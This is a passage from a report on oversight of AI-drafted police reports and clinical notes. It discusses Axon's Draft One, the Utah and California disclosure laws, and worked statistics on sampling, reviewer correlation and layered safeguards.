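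EFF opposes the use of AI to write police reports, and its conclusion that Axon designed Draft One to defy transparency is harsher than the evidence requires. A company might discard drafts because its customers don't want to store them. But EFF based its central findings on Axon's own manuals and statements. Axon replied that the product had safeguards "to make its use visible at every stage", with multiple layers of accountability. The signature and logs showed that an officer had used Draft One, but not what the AI had written.

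### New laws and product changes

Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah's SB 180, which BillTrack50 (2025) lists as taking effect on 7 May, requires a disclaimer on the report and a statement from the officer that they checked it for accuracy.

California went further with SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, which requires a police report to name the AI program, state that AI wrote all or part of it and carry the officer's signature. The police must keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report, and must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on (*California SB 524*, in the AGORA database of AI laws). In *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026) advise police leaders elsewhere to prepare for similar rules. They recommend that departments consider training, supervisors'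 reviews and supplier contracts as well as the time AI might save.

The California law also addresses Axon's worry about disclosure by providing that an AI draft does not count as an officer's statement. If an officer deletes a suspect's confession from the draft because it never happened, a lawyer can still ask about the change but can't treat the draft as the officer's earlier account.

Axon has since changed the product. Its March 2026 guide describes a department-wide report on Draft One use, which addresses part of EFF's criticism. Departments can also keep the first draft, a feature that Axon had announced for December 2025. This feature is off by default so that the software doesn't store drafts before a department has updated its retention rules. Departments can have drafts deleted with the footage, but a California department that keeps reports longer than footage would break the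 law by doing so.

Even a saved draft doesn't show where every sentence came from. Officers can speak or type extra details for the AI to work into the draft, and Axon doesn't store those details. If the draft mentions a knife and nobody mentions one in the recording, the officer may have added it or the AI may have invented it. The log shows only that the officer added something. Saving the officer's additions with the draft would solve this.

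Other proposals have gone less far or much further. The Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made police publish their AI policies and information about how they use generative AI. This would help defence lawyers, because one department may block drafts for all arrests while its neighbour allows them. The state Senate passed the bill 28–0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) does not show that the House passed it. EFF recounts that prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided not to accept any police narrative produced with AI assistance. But without a label or log of AI use, prosecutors have to rely on officers to admit using it.

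### Finding the outputs to sample

Neither VA nor Lafayette could list its AI-written records, and an organisation can't take a random sample of those records without a list. Sampling from all records is a poor substitute. Suppose a police force writes 10,000 reports a year, AI drafts 2,000 of them, and 1% of the AI drafts lead to a report with a serious error. If the force can list the AI reports, a perfect check of 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. If it draws the 300 from all 10,000 reports, only about 60 will be AI reports, and the chance falls to about 45%.

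Drift is even harder to notice. If the error rate starts at 2% in every kind of report and doubles in those that AI drafted, the overall rate rises only to 2.4%. A supervisor who saw the increase couldn't tell whether the AI, a new group of recruits or chance had caused it.

A label lets the team draw the sample, but the team needs other records to understand an error. Suppose a report describes a suspect making a threatening gesture. The label shows that AI was involved, the first draft shows whether the AI or the officer added this claim, and the video may show whether the gesture happened. If the team had only the label and the report, it would need other evidence to count the claim as an error.

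Software should apply the label, because people forget to and sometimes have a reason not to. Axon's automatic footer can do this, but officers can delete it before submitting a report. A hidden field in the record, which staff can search but not edit, would be more reliable. Text from a purpose-built scribe is easy to label because the scribe writes directly to the draft field. Text from a chat tool is harder to label because it looks like any other text once a clinician has pasted it into a note. VA could add a button that transfers text from the chat tool to the record and labels it automatically, though some clinicians would still copy and paste.

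Keeping drafts also creates a risk. If a hospital stored an uncorrected draft in the patient's record, another doctor might read the wrong dose there. The hospital should keep drafts where only the quality team can open them, and delete them on a schedule that leaves time for sampling and complaints.

### The safeguards in figures

Suppose the invented hospital labels everything and uses all its safeguards. The scribe could draft 10,000 notes a month, of which 200 would contain one serious error each. Excluding children, visits with interpreters and other difficult cases leaves 7,000 notes with 100 errors. Clinicians catch 60 of these before signing, and the quality team finds every error in the 300 signed notes it checks.

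| Stage | AI-drafted notes | Serious errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions or review | 10,000 | 200 |
| Narrower scope | 7,000 | 100 |
| Clinicians' review | 7,000 | 40 |
| Correction of errors found in the sample | 7,000 | About 38 |

By the usual detection formula, the team's chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 40/7,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

The expected number of errors found is 300 × 40/7,000, or about 1.7. The team will probably find at least one, but about 38 of the 40 faulty notes will stay in the record unless the discovery leads to a wider search.

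The team also learns little from the sample about the earlier safeguards. If it finds two errors, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about six faulty notes to about 170 in the 7,000. That range includes both 40 and 100, so the team can't tell whether the clinicians caught 60 errors or none.

Access controls don't appear in the table because all 200 errors come from authorised staff using the scribe properly. Training is reflected in the clinicians' 60%. If better training raised that to 70%, 30 errors would remain, so the chance of finding one in the sample would fall to about 72%.

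The table may also overstate the benefit of narrowing the scribe's scope, because clinicians still have to write the other 3,000 notes and they make mistakes too. If the scribe had drafted those notes and clinicians had again caught 60% of the errors, 40 would have remained, or 1.3% of the notes. If clinicians make a serious error in 1% of the notes they write themselves, the narrower scope prevents only ten errors, not 40. If they make one in 2%, it adds 20. The hospital needs to check some notes written without the scribe before concluding that excluding a group has made its patients safer.

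### When the safeguards miss the same errors

The 82% figure is based on the assumption that the quality team can find any error the clinicians missed. That may well be wrong, because the remaining errors have already got past a careful reader. If the transcript has the wrong dose, a clinician who doesn't remember the right one will sign the draft, and a reviewer who compares the note with the same transcript will pass it.

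The table shows how the result changes if the team can recognise only some of the 40 remaining errors:

| Remaining errors the team can recognise | Expected number found in 300 notes | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.7 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the team finds no errors in its sample each month, so by the rule of three it would report an error rate of no more than 1%. It would report the same rate even if 400 notes had the wrong dose, because it couldn't recognise those errors.

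A second reviewer for every note has the same weakness. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If their misses have a correlation of *φ*, the share that both miss is:

0.16 + 0.24*φ*

Of the 100 errors in the 7,000 drafts, 16 would then get past both reviewers if *φ* is 0, 28 if it is 0.5 and 40 if it is 1. In the last case, the hospital pays for a second review of 7,000 notes that catches no errors the first missed. To estimate the real figure, it could give both reviewers the same seeded errors and count how many they both miss.

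Safeguards can also weaken at the same time. Suppose that in a quiet month clinicians catch 80 of the 100 errors and the quality team reads 500 notes, while in a busy month clinicians catch 40 and the team reads only 100 notes. On average, clinicians still catch 60 errors a month and the team still reads 300 notes. But the team has a 76% chance of finding an error in the quiet month, when 20 remain, and only a 58% chance in the busy month, when 60 remain. The hospital should therefore protect the quality team's time when the wards are busiest.

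One administrative decision can remove several safeguards together. When VA classed the chat tools as ordinary software, it removed the requirements for testing, monitoring and specific training. In Draft One, a single settings page controls the blocked incidents, seeded errors, minimum edits, disclosure footer and saved drafts. An administrator who wants to spare officers some work could turn off most of these in a few minutes. Axon logs such changes, but a department would be safer if a second person had to approve them.

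The safeguards need different sources of information to catch different errors. The quality team could check the doses in its sample against the recording instead of the transcript, and software could compare every note with the separately entered prescriptions. If 25 of the 40 remaining errors were wrong doses and the software caught 20 of those, 20 errors would be left. Catching those 20 wrong doses would prevent far more harm than catching the two or so errors that the monthly sample finds, but the software would not detect a missing allergy that the doctor never entered anywhere else.
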